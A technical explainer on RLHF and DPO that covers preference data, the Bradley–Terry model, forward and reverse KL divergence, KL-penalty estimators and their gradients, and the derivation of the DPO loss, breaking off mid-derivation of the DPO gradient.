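# Direct preference optimisation and RLHF: the reference policy and the KL penalty

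## Preference data, reward models and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers usually apply them late in training, to a model that can already follow instructions. RLHF first fits a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. DPO trains the language model directly on the compared answers, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a simpler way to optimise the same objective as RLHF, which is to raise the reward while keeping the language model close to a fixed model called the reference policy.

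RLHF and DPO are both supposed to keep the trained model near the reference policy, but it is not obvious what keeps it there in each case, because the two methods work on different text. In RLHF, the model generates new answers throughout training, and the training code can compare each one with the reference. DPO uses only answers that existed before the run began, and the model generates nothing during training.

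### Policies and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer y to a prompt x, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out at the start of their tutorial:

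π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × … × π(t_m|x, t₁, …, t_(m−1))

Here t₁ to t_m are the tokens of the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. Real answers have hundreds of tokens and tiny probabilities, so programs use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

A language model can be seen as assigning each prompt a probability distribution over complete answers. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a policy and write it π. In most games and control problems, a policy chooses a series of actions, and the outside world responds between them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat an entire answer as a single action, which is reasonable because the model's own sampling is the only source of randomness between tokens.

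After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of an enormous text collection, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France, to which a base model may respond by listing similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by using demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and adjusting the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. The fine-tuned model is normally the starting point for RLHF or DPO, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy, π_ref. The policy and the reference are therefore identical when RLHF or DPO begins.

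### Preference data and the reward model

Demonstrations show only good answers, so a preference dataset adds worse ones for comparison. Each entry holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for "win" and "lose"). Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, while the rejected one advises the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it.

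A preference label marks one answer as better than another. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer need not be correct, and both answers may be right or both wrong. Such data is appealing largely because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Labelling interfaces often record the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but reward-model training commonly reduces this to a win or loss.

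In the standard account of Rafailov and colleagues, both answers in each pair are sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference policy. But many popular datasets now contain answers from a mixture of models, with another language model as the judge. According to Lambert, the preferred answers for Olmo 3, an open model released in 2025, came from one model in the Qwen 3 family and the rejected answers from a much smaller one. Song and colleagues use a separate symbol, μ, for the distribution behind the dataset's answers to avoid assuming that it equals π_ref.

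To get from comparisons to scores, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each answer's reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. Under this model, noise leads a labeller to pick the lower-reward answer 27% of the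 time when the gap is 1.

Song and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model rules out cyclic preferences. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three reward values can reproduce that pattern. Finite rewards also never yield a preference of exactly 100%, although a unanimous preference cannot be distinguished from a narrow one in a dataset with a single label per pair.

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the average of

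−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset, which amounts to choosing the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. If the preferred answer already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. With equal scores it is 0.69, and with the preferred answer 1 point behind it is 1.31.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Rewards of 3 and 2 fit a comparison exactly as well as rewards of 103 and 102, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Such functions cannot be distinguished using preference data. Changing the scale of the rewards, however, does change the predictions. Doubling every reward turns a gap of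 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88.

### KL divergence in two directions

"Close to the reference policy" needs a measure, and both methods take theirs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)),

with the sum running over all answers y. In words, it is the average of the log-ratio between P and Q over answers drawn from P. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. People often speak of a "KL distance", but the value generally changes when P and Q trade places.

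Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the two directions come to

- reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37
- forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

This report follows Song and colleagues in calling the KL divergence "reverse" when the policy being trained comes first. Usage varies, and Zeng and colleagues call KL(π‖π_ref) "forward".

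Forward KL is larger here because the second answer has become five times rarer, and forward KL gives that change a weight of 0.5 where reverse KL gives it 0.1. The order reverses if training instead raises the probability of a third answer that the reference almost never produces, for example from π_ref = (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001) to π = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Reverse KL is again about 0.37, but forward KL is only 0.10. Reverse KL is more sensitive to the policy taking up answers that are improbable under the reference, and forward KL to the policy abandoning answers that the reference would often give.

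The two directions also require different data. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own answers, so the direct way to estimate it is to sample answers from the current policy and average their log-ratios. This requires new samples after every update because the policy has changed. Forward KL is an average over answers from the reference, which stays fixed, so one batch of samples can be used throughout training. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and Zeng et al. both show that minimising its loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of demonstrated answers to the policy, so a fixed set of demonstrations is enough.

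Reference samples can in principle replace policy samples for measuring reverse KL, if each one is weighted by π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). In the three-answer example, though, the answer that accounts for the drift appears only about once in every thousand reference samples, and needs a weight of 100. A dataset of ordinary size will often contain no instance of that answer for a given prompt, in which case reweighting can't recover its contribution.

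Work on related problems supports this difference. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training on a dataset that the reference policy generated once, and uses a forward-KL penalty because it can be computed from such a dataset. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) examines distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match a "teacher". Which model wrote the training text made little difference under forward KL but a great deal under reverse KL, where text that was likely under the student gave better results. This finding only partly applies to a reference policy, because the trained model is meant to stay near the reference rather than learn to match it. The same explanation holds in both settings, though. Reverse KL depends most on outputs to which the trained model gives probability and the other model does not,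 and the trained model's own samples are the most likely to include them.

### The shared objective and the two procedures

RLHF and DPO both begin from the following objective, which a policy π should make as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward when prompts come from a dataset and answers come from π. The second is the KL penalty, which is the reverse KL, averaged over the same prompts, times a positive coefficient β. Suppose the first answer in the two-answer example has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04 and the objective rises to 0.86. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the objective falls to 0.16, so staying at (0.5, 0.5) would have been better.

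The undetermined constant in the reward does not change which policy is best, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises the expected reward by that amount under any policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and their derivation of DPO depends on it.

RLHF optimises the objective in two stages. It first fits a reward model to the preference dataset. It then repeatedly draws a prompt, samples an answer from the current policy, scores the answer with the reward model, subtracts a penalty based on the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference, and updates the policy. The update often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each step. Researchers call this process online learning because the answers come from the current policy. The human labels need not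 be new, and the reward model usually stays fixed during the second stage.

DPO is an offline method that learns from a fixed dataset. For each pair, it computes the log-probability of both answers under the policy and under the reference. A classification loss then pushes the policy-to-reference log-ratio of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, with β as a scaling factor. Because the reference never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed once, before training, and stored, which Lambert recommends to save memory. Training then uses π_ref only through two stored numbers per pair.

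In RLHF, an explicit penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and it is computed on answers sampled from the current policy. If training makes a strange answer common, that answer soon appears among the samples and is penalised. DPO has no term that averages over the policy's own answers, so any closeness to the reference has to come from the form of the loss and the pairs in the dataset. Authors disagree about how well this constrains the policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF, and Lambert writes that β sets the KL divergence explicitly. Song and colleagues prove that a policy can fit the DPO loss well and still have an infinite reverse KL when the reference policy gives some possible answers zero probability, whereas RLHF can always control the reverse KL. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very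 small reference probabilities can still allow a finite but large divergence, which the pairs in the dataset may not reveal.

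## The KL penalty in RLHF: where it is computed and what it is for

One training step in the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF goes like this:

1. The training code draws a prompt x and samples an answer y from the current policy.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer.
3. The frozen reference model processes the same answer, and the code computes the policy-to-reference log-ratio of each token.
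4. The code subtracts β times this log-ratio from the reward at each token. The reward model's score usually counts at the last token.
5. The reinforcement-learning algorithm makes a token more likely if the rewards that followed it were better than expected, and less likely if they were worse.

The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer. The answer as a whole therefore earns the penalised reward that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write as

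R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the second term equals β times the reverse KL.

Suppose an answer of three tokens has a reward of 2. The policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.18, −0.22 and 1.61. With β = 0.1, the total deduction is 0.16 and the penalised reward is 1.84. Nearly all of the deduction comes from the third token, which is five times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The second token adds a small bonus because it is less probable under the policy, which makes its log-ratio negative. The average log-ratio over all the policy's answers cannot be negative.

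The reference model has to process every new answer, so RLHF, unlike DPO, keeps it loaded for the whole run.

### PPO's clipping is a separate limit

PPO has a limit on movement of its own. Sampling is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates on one batch of answers, and during those updates it compares the current policy with π_old, the version that generated the batch. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, show this limit and the KL penalty side by side in the objective of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. For each token, the clipped part is

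min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. If ε is 0.2 and the answer did better than expected, the expression stops growing once the token's probability has risen 20% above its value under π_old, so its gradient for that token is zero. *DISA* (2026) points out that PPO clips these ratios for each token rather than for the answer as a whole.

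When the next batch arrives, the current policy becomes the new π_old, and clipping is then measured against that policy. A token that starts with a probability of 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch reaches 38% after twenty batches without crossing the clipping limit. The reference policy stays fixed, so the token's log-ratio against it has grown to 3.6, and with β = 0.1 the KL penalty subtracts 0.36 from the reward each time the policy produces the token. The KL penalty therefore discourages cumulative drift that clipping does not limit. If the code uses each batch for only one update, ρ equals 1 at that update and clipping has no effect.

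### From melodies to instruction following

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it in *Sequence Tutor* to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. For melodies, they trained a network on existing melodies and froze a copy of it. They then trained a second copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following rules of music theory and penalising it at every note by the log-ratio of its probability for that note to the frozen copy's.

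Earlier work had used the pre-trained network only as a starting point, so reinforcement learning could overwrite what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wanted to retain that knowledge because a handful of rules captures only part of what makes a melody good. They also distinguished their method from Ψ-learning, an older method whose prior is the policy from the previous iteration. Using that prior makes each update conservative, much as PPO's clipping does, but it does not keep the policy close to its starting point.

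Ziegler and colleagues took the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters in their version, and to reward models fitted to human comparisons. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made the results hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and let β vary:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

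β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

In one experiment the target KL was 8 nats (a nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms). If the measured KL is 8.4, the relative error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. If the KL is 12, the error is 0.5, but the controller caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The experimenter chooses the target KL, and the controller adjusts β to hold the policy there.

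OpenAI used a fixed KL coefficient for InstructGPT, the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters gave poor scores both to a model trained with no penalty and to one with a coefficient of 2, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. These results show that some penalty helps, but not why, since ratings would fall whether the unpenalised model had exploited the reward model, lost its fluency or begun to repeat itself.

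### Three purposes

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, it acts as an entropy bonus that favours varied output, and in their style tasks it is part of the task's definition. Later authors often don't distinguish these reasons, but different evidence supports each.

The first reason for the KL penalty is that, if labellers compared answers from the reference policy, the reward model's scores for very different answers are extrapolations. A policy trained for high scores may then learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as over-optimisation. One remedy is to keep collecting labels on the policy's newest answers. Ziegler and colleagues tried this, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. In 71% of comparisons on a summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the resulting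 policy to one trained with a fixed reward model. On the style tasks, they preferred the two about equally.

If the penalty mainly compensates for errors in the reward model, a better reward model should allow a smaller β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found this pattern. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, while with a 70-billion-parameter reward model it dropped less and reached a higher peak at a smaller β. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, fell less at low β. GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models, so this benchmark would tend to miss errors that the judge and the reward models share.

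The KL penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward model if the reward omitted a quality that mattered. In the style tasks, labellers chose the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and relevant. A string of cheerful words might deserve a high score for positivity and still be useless as a continuation of a story. Ziegler and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a reward known exactly, the output of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so reward-model error could not explain any loss of quality. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the reward rose and the text became less natural.

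### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

The case for the third purpose rests on an identity:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y)]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and the expectation is over the policy's answers. Reducing the KL therefore favours a policy that spreads its probability widely and gives answers that are likely under the reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity to show that the best policy under the penalty gives a non-zero probability to every answer that the reference can give. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer or one kind of answer.

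A non-zero probability can be extremely small, however. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the policy would look like if training solved the shared objective perfectly. For any two answers to the same prompt, the best policy π* satisfies

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

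This follows from the formula for the best policy, which the next section derives. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.001, a value in common use, it becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely, so nobody will ever sample the other in practice, even though its probability is not zero.

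A different problem arises when two answers have equal rewards, because they keep the ratio they had under the reference policy. If two correct answers start at 30% and 3%, and training removes all the wrong ones, they end at about 91% and 9%, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Lowering β does not change this ratio, because β only scales the difference in reward, which is zero here.

Other authors attribute the loss of diversity to different parts of the objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the reverse KL, which has a reputation for "mode-seeking", or settling on one peak of a distribution that has several. It adds that GRPO's penalty towards the reference limits drift but still allows the policy to collapse onto a single high-reward solution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as one bell curve, to a complicated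 target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either direction of KL. They also show that switching the penalty to forward KL leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the collapse, and that the KL term opposes it but needs careful tuning. That is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, in which a large β keeps the policy near the reference's spread of answers but lowers the reward.

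To test their analysis, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts less collapse than this, since the best policy would keep the starting model's ratio between the two numbers, and the runs that settled on 2 went against that ratio. The objective does not promote the rarer answer, but some of the collapse must have come from the training process, which works from finite samples and can reinforce whichever answer happens to come up more often.

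Their remedy changes the reward but not the penalty. Among answers above a quality threshold, it gives those that are less likely under the reference a bonus of β times the gap in log-probability, which cancels the reference's bias. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The loss of diversity is a practical problem in mathematics and coding, where users can sample many attempts and keep one that works. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning often raises the share of problems solved in one attempt while lowering the share solved in at least one of several attempts.

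### Estimating the penalty with K1 and K3

Nobody can compute the reverse KL over all possible answers, so the code estimates it from samples. Two estimators are in wide use. Write u for a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Then

K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u.

K1 is the log-ratio from the training step above. K3, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, adds u − 1, where u = π_ref / π. This term has an expected value of zero under the policy, because Σ π · (π_ref / π) = Σ π_ref = 1. Both estimators are therefore unbiased, meaning that the expected value of each is the true KL.

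K3 is popular because it varies less from sample to sample when the policy is close to the reference. Suppose the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.55 and 0.45. The true KL is 0.005. K1 gives 0.095 for the first answer and −0.105 for the second, so a reliable average takes many samples. K3 gives 0.004 and 0.006. This advantage can disappear when the policy is farther from the reference. If the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, K1 gives 0.59 and −1.61, while K3 gives 0.14 and 2.39, so K3's values are spread at least as widely as K1's.

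Training requires the gradient of the KL, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and an unbiased estimate of the KL does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. A change in the parameters alters the value of the estimate on each sampled answer, and it also alters how often the policy samples each answer. For an estimator K, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π]

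The code computes only one of the two terms, depending on where the programmer puts the KL estimate. If the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes ∇K on the sampled answers but ignores how the sampling itself would change, so it gives only the first term. If the estimate is in the reward, it is treated as a constant that multiplies ∇log π, which gives only the second term.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences of putting the estimate in the loss and found the practice in open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. For K1 the first term is zero on average:

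E[∇log π] = Σ π · (∇π / π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The gradient of K1 averages to zero over samples from the current policy, so adding K1 to the loss adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct KL gradient, because the only term this omits is that same zero average.

Suppose the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let p be the probability of the first. The slope of the true KL with respect to p is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Since training reduces the penalty, this positive slope pulls p back down towards the reference policy's 0.5. With K1 in the loss, the first answer contributes a slope of 1/0.9 and appears 90% of the time, while the second contributes −1/0.1 and appears 10% of the time. The average is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, whereas K1 in the reward gives the correct average of 2.20.

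With K3 in the loss, the average slope is 4.44, which is the slope of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse"). The slopes match because ∇K3 contains the factor u = π_ref / π, which reweights the policy's samples as if they had been sampled from the reference. In a real answer, this reweighting applies only to the next token, while the text before it is still generated by the policy. A forward KL over whole answers would use text generated by the reference, so K3 in the loss resembles a forward KL only at the token level.

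Reverse and forward KL penalties lead to different policies. Suppose the first answer has a reward of 1, the second has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best policy under reverse KL produces the second answer about once in 22,000 samples. Under forward KL, it does so about once in 21, because forward KL more heavily penalises a policy for rarely producing answers that the reference often produces.

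In practice the difference may be small while the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and found that K3 in the loss and a correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar KL values. K1 in the loss had the highest KL for the same reward, as expected without an effective penalty. The results for K3 and the correct gradient diverged when they trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one that it initially differed from greatly. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

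Another estimator, K2 = ½(log u)², is biased but has the correct gradient when used in the loss. Ou and colleagues used it for diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training collapsed with K1, stagnated with K3 and worked with K2. Their estimates cover whole answers and use approximate probabilities, so the exponential in K3 can become very large. This problem is less severe when K3 is applied token by token in ordinary language models.

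### Testing the four placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the K1 and K3 estimators, each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition-style training problems in MATH, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward came from an automatic checker that compared the final answer with the known solution, not from human preferences or a learned reward model.

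| Estimator and placement | Average slope in the two-answer example (true value 2.20) | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Full or partial collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

The negative slope for K3 in the reward suggests why those runs collapsed. K3 is large for an answer that has become much rarer than it was under the reference, 2.39 against 0.14 for the common answer in the example. Deducting it from the reward trains the policy to avoid the rare answer even more, which moves the policy farther from the reference. K1 has the opposite effect because it is negative for the rare answer, so deducting it gives a bonus. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports a related problem with a method that uses the KL of later tokens to judge earlier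 ones. K3 is never negative, so it could only penalise, and K1 worked better on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

Both stable placements gave better results at smaller β, and K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain was larger inside the training domain (15.94%) than outside it (3.65%).

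Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. In support, they added K3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient (in the example, 4.44 − 2.25 = 2.20 after rounding). The setup that had collapsed with K3 in the reward alone now trained well and outperformed K3 in the loss alone. But the same β can produce penalties of different strengths. K3 in the loss has twice the correct slope in the two-answer example, and weaker penalties did better throughout these runs, so some of the gain may come from a weaker penalty. A comparison at matched KL would help separate the two explanations.

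These results are also limited as evidence about RLHF because the rewards came from answer checkers. The gradient calculations apply whatever the source of the reward, and the early RLHF systems already used K1 in the reward, but the benefit of a small β is less likely to carry over. A learned reward model might become less accurate when the policy writes in an unfamiliar way, but a checker does not, so the first of the three purposes of the KL penalty largely disappears when a checker supplies the reward. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no KL penalty did best, and some recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

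The penalty did help when training was asynchronous. Large runs often generate answers on some machines while other machines update the policy, so the answers come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way on an arithmetic puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

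With such delayed samples, none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient of the KL over whole answers. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight the samples to correct for the mismatch. Weights for single tokens are manageable, but the weight for a long answer varies widely because it is a product of hundreds of ratios. DPO works entirely with samples from another distribution, and Tang and Munos note that for such samples a penalty on the squared log-ratio is the only one that leaves the best policy unchanged.

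## How DPO is derived from the RLHF objective

RLHF approaches the best policy gradually, by sampling answers and adjusting the policy to their scores. The objective it shares with DPO also has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work. This solution is hard to use directly for language models because it includes a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the best policy, then substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the sum cancels.

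### Solving for the best policy

Take one prompt x and suppose that every answer y has a known reward. The expected reward and the reverse KL are both averages over the policy's own answers, so a single sum holds the whole objective:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

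This sum would be a KL divergence if the quantities π_ref · exp(r/β) were probabilities, but they do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total fixes that. The total is known as the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

and the division produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Putting Z · π* in place of π_ref · exp(r/β) leaves

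J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective, and the maximum is β · log Z(x). π* is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and the results rescaled so that they sum to one.

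For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. These sum to Z = 2.79, so the best policy is about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Its expected reward is 1.35, up from 0.7 under the reference, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.32. The objective is therefore 1.03, which equals log Z. A policy that always gave the third answer would get a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be 1.61 and its objective only 0.39, below the 0.7 from leaving the reference unchanged.

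Anyone can compute Z by hand when there are only three possible answers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. A program can still compute π_ref · exp(r/β) for any particular answer, but without Z it cannot turn that number into a probability, and it cannot sample from π* directly.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

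r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Someone who knew the best policy could use this equation to recover each answer's reward, except for the term β · log Z(x), which is the same for all answers to a prompt. The remaining part, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward, which Rafailov and colleagues write as r̂.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
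| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Log-ratio, β = 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |
| Log-ratio, β = 0.1 | −18.39 | −8.39 | 1.61 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.1 | −1.84 | −0.84 | 0.16 |

With β = 1, the implicit reward is the log-ratio. Each value is 1.03 below the true reward, so neighbouring answers still differ by 1.

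With β = 0.1, the best policy favours the third answer far more strongly. It gives the second answer about once in 15,000 samples and the first about once in 190 million. Its KL divergence is 1.61, almost the same as for a policy that always gives the third answer. The log-ratios are now 10 apart, and multiplying them by 0.1 recovers the reward gaps of 1. This works only with the β used to derive the policy. Multiplying by 1 instead would incorrectly give reward gaps of 10.

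### From preferences to the DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When both answers belong to the same prompt, β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β · log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

The right-hand side contains no reward model and no sum over answers. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the third and second answers differ by 1, which gives a preference probability of 0.73, just as the true rewards do.

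The cancellation also means that DPO does not have to estimate β · log Z, which drops out exactly when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. At the best policy, every answer earns this same penalised reward. In the example, the three answers earn 0 + 1.03, 1 + 0.03 and 2 − 0.97. Rafailov and colleagues point out that policy gradients can become very noisy if the RLHF algorithm does not subtract this common level. RLHF systems estimate it with a second learned model, or use the score of a human-written answer as a stand-in.

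The best policy π* is still unknown. The last step puts the trainable policy π in its place and chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Minimising the negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

L = −E[ log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. RLHF then needs a second stage to find the optimal policy for the fitted reward, but DPO does not, because every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. Setting r = β · log(π/π_ref) makes π_ref · exp(r/β) equal to π. Those values sum to 1, so Z is 1 and the formula for the optimal policy returns π itself. DPO training therefore changes which reward the policy is optimal for, until that reward fits the labels as well as possible.

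### The gradient and its weights

Let u be the expression inside σ, the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u, and the chain rule gives

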